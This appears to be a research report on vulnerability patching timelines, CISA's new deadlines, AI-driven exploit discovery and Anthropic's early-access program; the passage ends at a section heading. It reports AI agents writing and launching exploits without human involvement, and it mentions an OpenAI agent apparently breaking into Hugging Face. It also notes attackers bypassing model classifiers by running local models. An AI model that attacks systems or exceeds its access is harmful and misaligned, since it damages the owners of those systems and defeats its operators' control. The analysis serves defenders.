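CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which reduce to the following rules:

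| Deadline | Flaw in the KEV catalog | Flaw not in the KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | Total control, and the machine is exposed or the attack can be automated | None |
| 3 days | Partial control, exposed and automatable | Total control, exposed and automatable |
| 14 days | All other cases | Exposed, and either automatable or total control, but not both |
| 60 days | None | Exposed only, or automatable on a machine that is not exposed |
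| Next major upgrade or rebuild | None | Neither exposed nor automatable |

An agency may therefore have to fix a flaw within three days before anyone has seen an attack. The same flaw can also have different deadlines on different machines. Copy Fail gives an attacker total control, but it probably would not count as automatable because the attacker first needs an account. Once it was in the KEV catalog, an agency would have had three days to patch an exposed server and 14 days to patch an internal one.

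A working exploit for Copy Fail was already public the day before CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog. Under the new rules, an exposed server would have had a 14-day deadline at that point, while an internal server could have waited for its next major upgrade. The full version of SSVC treats a flaw as more urgent when a public exploit exists, but the federal version uses only the KEV catalog to determine exploitation status.

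Inside Privacy explains that agencies can change a patching deadline by changing the facts it depends on, for example by taking a machine off the internet. Where the rules require a check for a break-in, CISA recommends collecting evidence before patching, because switching off a machine erases the data in its memory. The agency should then submit a report within 72 hours of the KEV listing.

Agencies must meet the new deadlines by 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive. CISA has already set some very short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had two days to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

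CISA argues that agencies can fix the most urgent flaws faster if they postpone others. At one large agency it studied, 1 per cent of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who formerly ran CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

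CISA also has limited power to enforce its directives. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that over 75 per cent of federal civilian agencies missed the deadline in a separate directive on cloud security. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that CISA cannot compel them to comply. An order from CISA therefore does not guarantee compliance, but the figure can't be used to predict how many agencies will miss the new patching deadlines, because securing cloud settings is a different task.

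### An example with 1,000 flaws and 100 fixes

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 open flaws and can fix 100 of them, and that attackers will exploit 36 of the 1,000. This matches the rate in a study cited by Akhoundali and colleagues, in which attackers had exploited 4,008 of 111,331 CVEs published over five years, or 3.6 per cent.

The estimates below assume that the KEV catalog contains a third of the exploited flaws, the same share as it has of VulnCheck's list.

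| Order of fixing | Exploited flaws fixed, out of 36 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 | 3.6 per cent of 100 |
| CVSS exploitability | At most 19 | Precision of 0.19 |
| KEV catalog, then random | 14 | 12 from the catalog and 2 by chance |
| KEV catalog, then CVSS exploitability | At most 24 | Both figures, assuming they are independent |
| EPSS | 18 | Hypothetical recall of 50 per cent |
| BOD 26-04 deadlines | At least 12 | Every KEV flaw has a deadline of 14 days or less |

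The CVSS result is probably better than most organisations would get, because it uses the highest precision in the research and most organisations sort by the overall score instead of the exploitability part. If the flaws had the same severity ratings as the CVE records of 2026, about 106 of the 1,000 would be critical, so the critical flaws alone would use up all the capacity.

The KEV catalog is the best place to start because all 12 of its fixes address exploited flaws, but it cannot protect the first organisations that attackers target. The EPSS row is illustrative, not measured. EPSS would have to place 25 of the 36 flaws in its top 100, a recall of 69 per cent, to beat the KEV catalog and CVSS combined. The figure for BOD 26-04 assumes that no more than 100 flaws have deadlines of 14 days or less. SSVC's recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the organisation's own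 systems.

All these results depend on how many flaws attackers exploit. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports that the exploited share of all CVEs has fallen from about 1.5 per cent to under 1 per cent. If attackers exploited only 10 of the 1,000 flaws, then even with a perfect ranking, 90 of the 100 fixes would go to flaws that nobody was going to exploit. The KEV catalog would list about three of the 10.

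### Whether the rankings still work when exploits are cheap

Using data on 1,632 exploited flaws in the EU's vulnerability database, Mayoral-Vilches argues that EPSS and CVSS are already failing. Flaws with the highest EPSS scores took longer than others to appear in the catalog of exploited flaws, and nearly half of those that appeared fastest had low EPSS scores. For flaws published from 2024 to 2026, the typical delay was between 3 and 11 days in every CVSS severity band, so defenders had little extra time to patch flaws with low scores.

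This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Of the 1,632 flaws in the European data, 1,628 are also in CISA's catalog, so the data add little to it. More importantly, the data contain only exploited flaws. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days, and testing it requires unexploited flaws for comparison and scores from before the first attacks. Critical flaws could still be ten times as likely to attract attackers as medium ones, even if attackers took a week to exploit either kind. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security products. Still, the CVSS result gives administrators a reason not to assume that they can safely leave a medium-severity flaw unpatched for months.

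Exploits that are easy to produce create a different problem for EPSS, which was trained on attacks made when writing an exploit usually took skilled work. Attackers had a reason to concentrate on flaws in popular products, where the effort was more likely to be worthwhile. If AI makes obscure flaws worth attacking, EPSS will score them too low until enough of the new attacks appear in its data, and daily updates will help only if someone detects those attacks.

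The KEV catalog would remain accurate, because it records attacks that have happened. But if attackers can hit many organisations within hours of the first use, a listing the next day would come too late for more of them. A public exploit would also become a less useful signal. At present, about 25 of the 1,000 flaws in the example would have an exploit on GitHub. If AI raised that number to 500, an organisation with capacity for 100 fixes would need another way to choose among them.

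AI could also change the answers in SSVC. If it let attackers automate an attack that used to need a person, the deadline for fixing an exposed flaw that gives total control would drop from 14 days to three. A flaw on an internal machine would move from "next upgrade" to a 60-day deadline. At the agency CISA studied, 60 per cent of flaws were in the "next upgrade" group. In the extreme case where AI made all of them automatable, an agency with 1,000 open flaws would have to fix 600 more within 60 days.

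Information about the organisation's own network should remain more reliable than forecasts of attackers' behaviour. Making exploits easier to write does not change which machines are reachable from the internet or which ones a hospital needs to treat patients. An accurate inventory therefore becomes more valuable as those forecasts get worse.

### Whether missing analysis has caused late patches or breaches

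The evidence for this link is mostly indirect, so the link is plausible but not established. The Commerce Department's Inspector General judged that slow enrichment makes late patching more likely, and Bos counted the records without product names. Neither measured when organisations installed patches or traced a breach to a record that NIST had not analysed.

Copy Fail shows how a delay could happen. CISA listed it on 1 May, so a three-day deadline would have fallen on 4 May. NIST did not add SUSE's products until 7 May, so an agency that relied entirely on NIST's product names would have learned of its exposed SUSE servers three days after the deadline. But the record had listed the Linux kernel from the first day, so a scanner that checked kernel versions could have found them earlier. Administrators could also have read about such a prominent flaw in the news.

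The earlier example of 100,000 systems gives an idea of how large the effect could be. With a patching half-life of 30 days and an exploit one day after the patch, the total exposure was 4.23 million system-days. Suppose, for illustration, that the owners of 10 per cent of the systems learn about flaws only through NIST's product names.

| Product names from NIST | Extra exposure in the first year | Increase |
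|---|---|---|
| Nine days late | 90,000 system-days | 2% |
| Never added, and no other source | 3.2 million system-days | 76% |

Never analysing a record could therefore lead to far more harm than analysing it late. In practice the harm should be smaller than in the second row, because many systems update automatically and NIST mainly skips flaws it considers less important.

The February 2024 lapse in enrichment would allow a better test, because it had nothing to do with how dangerous the new flaws were. Researchers could compare how quickly organisations patched similar flaws published just before and just after the lapse began. If missing analysis delays patches, organisations whose scanners depend on the NVD should have slowed more than those whose scanners use vendors' data. Linking a breach to the lapse would be harder, because investigators would also have to show that the victim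 would have installed the patch in time if its scanner had reported the flaw.

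## Measuring the time between disclosure, attack and installed patch

A two-week delay in getting a patch to users does little harm if attackers need a month to exploit the flaw, but a lot if they need a day. Three delays matter: from disclosure to the first known attack, from a private report to the vendor's fix, and from the fix to its installation. All three are hard to measure because some cases never appear in the data.

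| Delay | Starts with | Ends with | Cases that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to attack | Publication of the flaw or patch | First known attack | Attacks nobody noticed, and flaws that attackers have not used yet |
| Report to fix | Private report to the vendor | Public patch | Reports that still have no fix |
| Fix to installation | Release of the patch, or a scanner's first detection of the flaw | Patch on the affected machines | Machines that no scanner covers |

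### From disclosure to the first known attack

Published figures for this delay in 2025 range from minus 7 days to 120 days. A negative figure means attackers used the flaw before a patch existed.

The lowest figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, which measures the time from a patch's release to the first attack. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) lists Mandiant's results as 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, 5 for 2023, minus 1 for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025. Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in the KEV catalog and found that the median had fallen from 8.5 days to 5. VulnCheck measured the time from the CVE record to the earliest evidence of an attack. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives VulnCheck's median as 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first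 half of 2026.

These figures differ mainly because they cover different flaws. VulnCheck includes every flaw, however old, whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the period. A flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2025 therefore counts as a delay of about six years. Mandiant gives much more weight to zero-days.

Mandiant's figure can fall without attackers writing exploits faster. Suppose that attackers use half of a year's exploited flaws 20 days before the patch and the other half 20 days after it, so the average is zero. If the share of zero-days grows to two thirds and the timings stay the same, the average falls to about minus 7 days. The figure fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that fall had happened by 2023, before language models were much use for writing exploits.

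The median delay between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack can also fall because more of the exploited flaws are new. Suppose attackers start using 50 of every 10,000 flaws within six months of publication and another 50 in the following six months. With steady publication, half of the flaws they start using in any half-year are less than six months old. If publication doubles from one half-year to the next, that share rises to two thirds and the median delay falls, even though each flaw is as likely to be attacked as before.

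VulnCheck's median seems to have shortened mostly because of flaws that attackers first used more than a month after publication, rather than because of faster attacks on new flaws. According to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*, the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day the CVE record appeared rose from 23.6 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025. It fell back to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck also found that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication had stayed at roughly 200.

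#### Attacks that nobody saw

Attacks may begin long before the first known one. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion campaign against users of Oracle's business software that Google began tracking in late September 2025. Investigators traced the use of the flaws back to 9 August, weeks before a patch was available, and found suspicious activity from 10 July. The measured delay differs by a month depending on which of those two dates is used.

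Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Fourteen of the 2025 zero-days were in edge devices, such as routers and firewalls, which connect an organisation's network to the internet. They think 14 is an undercount, because most edge devices cannot run the software that detects intrusions on ordinary computers.

Honeypots, decoy machines that record attacks, also give incomplete data. According to Zero Day Clock, a website that combines several lists of exploited flaws, honeypots have recorded attempts against only a quarter of the flaws in the KEV catalog, including 45 per cent of those in network devices, 2 per cent of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple products. The lists of exploited flaws often give the date someone added a flaw rather than the date attacks began.

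### Google's study of discovery and exploitation

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. The table combines figures from two reports on the study, Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) and Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

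| Measure | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws a month | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days a month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |

Exploitation remained rare even as monthly disclosures grew from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attacks on 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed that year. VulnCheck put the share at 1.4 per cent for the first half of the year, but its list is much broader, and a third of it consists of flaws in content management systems, the software behind many websites.

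Flaws that already had a patch account for most of the growth in Google's count. Subtracting zero-days from the total leaves two to three of these flaws a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026. Zero-days rose more slowly until August, when Google counted 22. If the 2026 average of 11 zero-days a month includes August, the other seven months averaged about nine, close to the 2025 level.

The growth is also confined to flaws that Google rates high risk. The count of other flaws was 99 for all of 2025 and 66 for eight months of 2026, which is the same monthly rate. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes the analyst Kelli Vanderlee, who explains that a high-risk flaw lets attackers have a direct and notable effect without major obstacles. Exploits for such flaws are usually reliable and work on a wide scale.

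To explain the increase, Google says it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to use AI on published patches and disclosures than to discover new zero-days. That could account for the growth in attacks on patched flaws, but so could a larger supply of serious, newly published flaws. These counts therefore cannot establish Google's broader claim that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation.

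#### Flaws that AI found

Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google rated 58 per cent of the AI-found flaws medium risk and 39 per cent low risk, compared with 28 and 69 per cent of other flaws. The AI-found flaws were therefore less likely to be low risk, but no more likely to be rated above medium, as about 3 per cent were in both groups.

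Google says much of the difference arises because researchers tend to use the tools on important infrastructure. It also warns that public data omit many AI-found flaws, partly because cloud providers often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

The research agent Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Google saw a group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within seven days. This shows how quickly attackers can act on a defender's discovery, but not whether they used AI to do it. By the end of June, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws in VulnCheck's data, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for all flaws.

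### Growth of the KEV catalog

According to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), CISA added 324 flaws to its catalog between 1 January and 27 November 2026, 45 per cent more than the 224 it added in the same period of 2025. It added 245 in all of 2025.

The count's monthly figures add up to its stated totals. A separate tally, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month*, has the same figures for every month from January to October in both years. It lists three fewer additions for November 2026, probably because it is a few days older.

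Most of the increase is recent:

| Period | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 132 | 146 | +11% |
| July | 20 | 26 | +30% |
| 1 August to 27 November | 72 | 152 | +111% |

The unusually quiet autumn of 2025 explains only part of the rise. If CISA had kept to its average rate from January to July 2025, it would have added about 85 flaws between August and late November, still far fewer than 152.

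VulnCheck's wider list also grew slowly at first. It recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, an average of 442 per half-year, and 495 in the first half of 2026. On that basis, VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* described actual exploitation as "a more measured story" than the headlines. That fitted the data then available, but the data end just before the steepest rise in CISA's catalog and Google's jump in zero-days in August.

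Additions to the catalog can rise for reasons unrelated to AI:

- CISA may work through older cases. The catalog's busiest months were November 2021, when it started, with 291 additions, and March 2022, with 226. Both came long before AI models could write useful exploits.
- More published flaws give attackers more to choose from, even if their methods stay the same.
- One vendor can have a bad year. Cisco's entries rose from 7 to 22, which accounts for 15 of the 100 extra additions.
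- More researchers may be looking for attacks, or CISA may accept evidence more quickly.

Older vulnerabilities do not explain the rise in 2026. Of the year's additions, 42 had a CVE number from 2023 or earlier, compared with 50 in the same period of 2025. Excluding these from both years, additions grew by 62 per cent. The increase was not limited to Cisco, as the number of vendors with at least one new entry rose from 92 to 123. The other two explanations are harder to rule out, because the catalog does not record how an attacker made an exploit or how investigators noticed the attack.

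The number of flaws that CISA marks as used in ransomware did not increase, with 28 in 2026 and 29 in the same period of 2025. CISA can add that mark later, so the number for the autumn's additions may still grow.

VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to published flaws fell from 1.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 1.4 per cent a year later, but the number of exploited flaws that administrators had to respond to rose. The lower ratio does not show that software is getting safer. Zero Day Clock avoids such ratios because the count of published flaws partly reflects how many organisations can issue CVE numbers.

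### What AI models can do in tests

Unlike attack counts, evaluations directly measure whether a model can write exploits. Two government bodies tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and Mosk summarises their results.

The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them.

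The institute also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The test networks had no active defenders.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a test called ExploitBench, in which a model must develop working exploits for software flaws in controlled environments. The score is the share of attack goals the model achieves.

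| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 |

The last two were the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what AI can do at the end of 2026.

The network test has no defenders, so it is easier than attacking a company whose staff watch for intruders and disconnect suspicious machines. This difference matters less when the target is an organisation without such staff or a server that nobody monitors, because a model that can write the exploit may face little further resistance there.

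Attackers also have limited access to the strongest models. The public versions restrict high-risk uses, and both companies give less restricted versions only to vetted security professionals. Attackers can get around this by running a weaker model on their own machines, where the developer cannot block requests.

### Attacks that investigators attribute to AI

In May 2026 Google announced that it had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit first.

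Google had high confidence that the attacker had used an AI model, but did not give its evidence in the announcement. It is hard to tell from finished code whether a model wrote it, since people and models can write similar code. Even clear signs of AI would not show whether the model discovered the flaw, wrote the whole exploit or only tidied up a person's work. The case is therefore stronger evidence of attackers' interest in AI than of how much time AI saves them.

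The evidence of AI's role is firmer in a second case. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Investigators found the attackers' automated system, which uses several AI agents, and victims' data on one of its servers, so they did not have to infer AI's role from the style of an exploit.

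*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also reports that the system targets flaws that vendors have just patched, and that it writes and launches exploits without human involvement. Its targets included French media, entertainment and education websites, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Google calls the attackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the code. It has not named a group or a government, and comments in Russian would not be enough to identify either.

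Whether this was the first such attack depends on the definition. Otto also mentions that in the same summer an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently without aiming at specific targets. Google's claim concerns people who set out to attack others.

Google found AI-driven tools in other campaigns too, including activity against a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. A group with links to China was building its own automated system, probably for espionage. Several groups are trying the approach, but these cases don't show how often it succeeds.

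#### Exploits that do not work

After the developers of PHP patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work, and AI had probably written them. But on 27 October CISA gave federal agencies two days to deal with PHP flaws that attackers had exploited, presumably the same ones. If so, attackers needed less than a week to produce a working exploit.

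Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, describes a similar problem at VulnCheck, whose staff review public exploits. By mid-August they had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, 87 per cent of the total for 2025. At that pace, the year's total would be about 40 per cent higher than in 2025. Fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-known flaws, but staff most often rejected a repository because it contained no exploit code.

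Some public exploits don't work, so counting them all overstates how many attackers can use. Defenders have to find out which ones are real. Attackers have an easier job because they can try an exploit and discard it if it fails. The automated attacks that Google studied left obvious traces, which should make them easier to detect than a careful human break-in. Known cases may therefore overstate AI's share of all attacks.

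### From a private report to a vendor's fix

Outsiders often cannot measure the delay between the first report of a vulnerability and the release of a patch, because the vendor and the finder may never publish the date of the report. The delay varies widely. React's developers released a patch four days after Davidson's report, while curl can hold back a finished fix for up to 56 days until its next regular release. A long delay may mean that the vendor is slow or that it wants time for testing.

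Average fix times usually cover only the flaws that vendors have fixed, and Anthropic's two-week figure for serious open-source bugs appears to be calculated this way. If the backlog of reports waiting for maintainers grows, the average can therefore understate how long fixes really take.

For zero-days, researchers can measure from the day someone detects an attack. In research that Mosk cites, the median time to a patch is nine days and the mean is 34 days. The vendor reacts within about a week in most cases but takes months in a few, and attackers already have a working exploit during that time.

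AI has clearly increased the number of flaws vendors must fix, but there is little sign that it has changed how long each fix takes at large firms. Mosk found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview took no longer to fix reported flaws, although they disclosed more than twice as many. These companies can pay for more staff and computing power, unlike many of the open-source projects that have fallen behind on Anthropic's reports.

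### From the fix to an installed patch

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* includes patching data drawn from more than a billion anonymised records, according to CISO Platform, and covers more than 13,000 organisations in 2025, according to CyberScoop. The patching data covers flaws in the KEV catalog, which organisations have the most reason to fix quickly. The flaw counts come from IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

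| Flaws in the KEV catalog | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number a typical organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |
| Share that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a complete fix | 32 days | 43 days |

A typical organisation seems to have finished fixing about the same number of flaws in both years, since 38 per cent of 11 and 26 per cent of 16 are both about four. The comparison is rough because the percentages cover all organisations together, but it suggests that the share fell because there were more flaws to fix, not because administrators fixed fewer. Verizon counted 527 million open flaws on individual machines in the 2025 data, up from 296 million a year earlier.

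A flaw does not count as completely fixed if even one machine remains unpatched. Organisations partly fixed another 58 per cent of the flaws and left 16 per cent untouched, according to Blizine (2026).

Counting machines one by one gives a better result. By day 28, 65 per cent of the individual cases were closed, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. The median time to a fix was nevertheless 43 days, probably because an organisation patches most of its machines fairly quickly and then takes weeks to reach the last few.

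Verizon used survival analysis, which keeps unfixed cases in the calculation for as long as they remain open and so avoids averaging only over completed fixes. Two biases remain. The measured time appears to start when a scanner detects the flaw, so it leaves out any earlier delay, such as one caused by a missing product name in the CVE record. Organisations that use scanners are also probably better at patching than others.

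If patching continued at a steady rate and left 35 per cent of known exploited flaws open after 28 days, their half-life would be about 18 days, which is between the 5-day and 30-day cases in the earlier exposure formula. Other flaws probably take longer to patch, because organisations prioritise known exploited ones.

Even the best-run organisations had 60 to 70 per cent of these cases open after one week. Simulint describes this as a ceiling that better tools and official deadlines did not remove. CISA's new three-day deadlines cover only some flaws, but they require much faster work than almost anyone in the data managed.

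The slowdown in 2025 came before Mythos Preview and before the largest increase in published flaws, so AI-driven discovery is unlikely to be its main cause. If the number of KEV flaws keeps growing and organisations can still complete only about four each, the share they complete will fall further. If the number rose 45 per cent from 16, a typical organisation would face about 23 and complete 18 per cent of them.

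Verizon also wrote that AI is shrinking the time defenders have "from months to mere hours". That may describe the fastest attacks, but VulnCheck's median was still 80 days in the first half of 2026. An administrator can't know which flaws will be attacked quickly, so the median is a poor guide to how quickly to patch.

### Machines that stay unpatched

Some machines never get the patch. The owner may have forgotten them, or the maker may have stopped issuing patches for the product. The owner of an unsupported machine can only replace it, disconnect it or shield it from attack.

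Internet scans can find some of these machines by contacting public addresses and recording which software responds and its version. They can't detect machines behind a firewall, and they may wrongly count a machine as vulnerable if a distribution has added the fix without changing the version number. Scans therefore work best for equipment that has to face the internet, such as routers and remote-access gateways. Attackers often target this equipment too, and flaws in edge and security devices made up 14 per cent of the exploited flaws in Google's study.

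Attackers run scans of their own, and honeypots record them. In the first week of September 2026, honeypots recorded attempts to exploit a 2017 flaw in the testing tool PHPUnit, a 2018 flaw in Fortinet equipment and a 2019 flaw in Citrix equipment, according to Zero Day Clock. The number of attempts does not measure how many vulnerable machines remain, because an automated scan costs almost nothing to run and can continue after they are all gone. But attackers would have little reason to keep scanning for so many old flaws if the exploits never worked.

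The oldest flaws CISA added to the catalog in 2026 date from 2008. Few makers support a product for 18 years, so some of the affected systems have probably long been out of support.

AI makes little difference to machines whose flaws have had public, working exploits for years. It matters more for rare unsupported products that attackers used to ignore, because a newly found flaw stays exploitable in every copy until the owner removes or isolates that copy.

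### Faster attacks and slow installation

AI has probably changed the time from disclosure to attack the most. Attackers now have systems that turn new patches into exploits without human help, and Google's count of exploited flaws that already had a patch more than doubled. The evidence that AI caused part of that increase is still indirect. Vendors' repair times have changed less, at least at large companies, and installation was already slowing before the strongest AI models appeared.

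Slow patch installation leaves the most systems exposed. At the steady rate implied by Verizon's data, about 35 per cent of machines are still open to an attack that comes 28 days after the flaw is detected. The share is about 86 per cent after four days, as with BeyondTrust, and 96 per cent after one day. Most of the added exposure from faster exploits therefore comes as the delay before attack falls from weeks to days. Attackers gain little from working even faster after that, but installing patches sooner would still help defenders a great deal.

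## Judging whether early AI access helps defenders more than attackers

Faster exploits do less harm if defenders have already found and fixed the flaws. One way to help them do this is to give them a powerful AI model before anyone else can use it. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Project Glasswing, and public CVE records now allow a first test of the results.

### Who had access, and when

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source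 security. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, because it first needed better safeguards against misuse.

Access changed several times over the next six months, as Anthropic describes in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Many launch partners are already using Mythos Preview |
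| 7 April | Anthropic announces the project |
| 19 May | IBM announces that it has joined |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries can join, including power, water and healthcare providers |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | A US export-control order leads Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone |
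| 26 June to 1 July | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, then Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block risky-looking requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

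### How Mosk measured the effect

The most detailed evidence comes from a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. Mosk used 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 entries from China's national vulnerability database that have no CVE number. The firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which could never join because Anthropic's terms bar companies under Chinese control.

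The study compares how much disclosures changed in each group, a method called difference-in-differences. The main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch. N is the number of flaws published in a firm's products in a month:

Effect = change in log(1 + N) at firms with access − change in log(1 + N) at Chinese firms

Using logarithms compares growth rates, and adding 1 makes it possible to include months with no flaws. If both groups' flaw counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the difference in growth is the effect of access. That difference was 0.784 on the log scale, a rise of about 120 per cent, or some 36 more flaws per firm each month on a base of 29.

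Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those with above-median potential damage, rose by about 150 per cent. AI tools find memory errors most easily because a crash confirms them, but disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also roughly doubled.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. The percentages below come from converting Mosk's estimates in the same way:

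| Comparison | Rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms | 119% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | 119% |
| Chinese firms, with a method that gives large firms more weight | 211% |
| Chinese firms, with a separate effect for changes since February 2026 | 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, to May 2026 only | 40% |

Adding Russian firms makes no difference because the nine in the sample had only ten flaws between them. The 63 per cent figure accounts for Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Anthropic released in February and that Chinese firms could not use either. The figure may be too low because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, so some of its effect would be counted in the earlier change.

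The 26 large firms, which include Oracle, Adobe and Intel, resemble the launch partners more closely than most of the Chinese firms do. Mosk ends that comparison in May because some of the large firms may have gained access in June. The comparison covers only the first two months, when the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller than it later became. Some of the 26 could also have been among the unnamed organisations with access from April, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The 40 per cent estimate is only weakly significant by conventional standards.

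The groups are hard to separate. Oracle, for example, averaged 28 flaws a month before the launch, 67 in April and May, and 719 from June to September, more than any launch partner. It either gained access to Mythos or achieved a similar increase with other tools.

#### Differences between the firms

Anthropic chose large US companies whose software is widely used, and such companies might have stepped up their searches for vulnerabilities anyway. Mosk found no clear divergence between the launch partners and Chinese firms before the partners began using the model, and no effect when he repeated the calculation with a made-up launch date a year earlier. These checks make it less likely that an existing trend explains the result, but they cannot rule out something else that happened to the same firms in spring 2026.

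The Chinese firms are also much smaller, and five of them account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. They follow different disclosure rules too. Since 2021, Chinese vendors have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix is available. These rules would not distort a comparison of growth rates unless they became stricter in April. Mosk found no sign that they did, since Chinese vendors published about 62 flaws of their own per month after the launch, up from 46.

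VulDB, an independent CNA that numbers many flaws in Chinese products, assigned 172 CVE numbers to such flaws in April but only 18 in July, before recovering in August. The drop temporarily reduced the Chinese count and could have made the effect of access look larger in those months.

### New findings and the time to fix them

The records suggest that the doubling in disclosures came from new findings rather than old reports that vendors had been holding back. At the firms with access, the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not rise relative to Chinese firms. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32.

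To see whether the extra work slowed repairs, Mosk used 658 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors. The programme records when it reported each flaw and publishes an advisory once the vendor has shipped a fix. Mosk found no slowdown among the firms with access relative to other vendors, and the estimate rules out one of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions also kept up, shipping fixes a median of one day after publication.

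These figures leave out flaws that no vendor has fixed yet. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, while Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Publishing 10,000 flaws at that pace would take about 21 months. It would still take about a year at the 800 a month implied by the method that gives large firms more weight. The two counts cover different organisations, so the comparison is rough, but the firms' queue of undisclosed findings may well have grown while their measured repair times stayed the same.

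At 470 a month, the firms would have removed about 2,800 extra flaws from the latest versions of their software in six months. Disclosures do not show how many flaws remain, so this could be a large or small part of the total. Users are safer only after they install the fixes, and the study does not measure whether they do.

### Where outside researchers went

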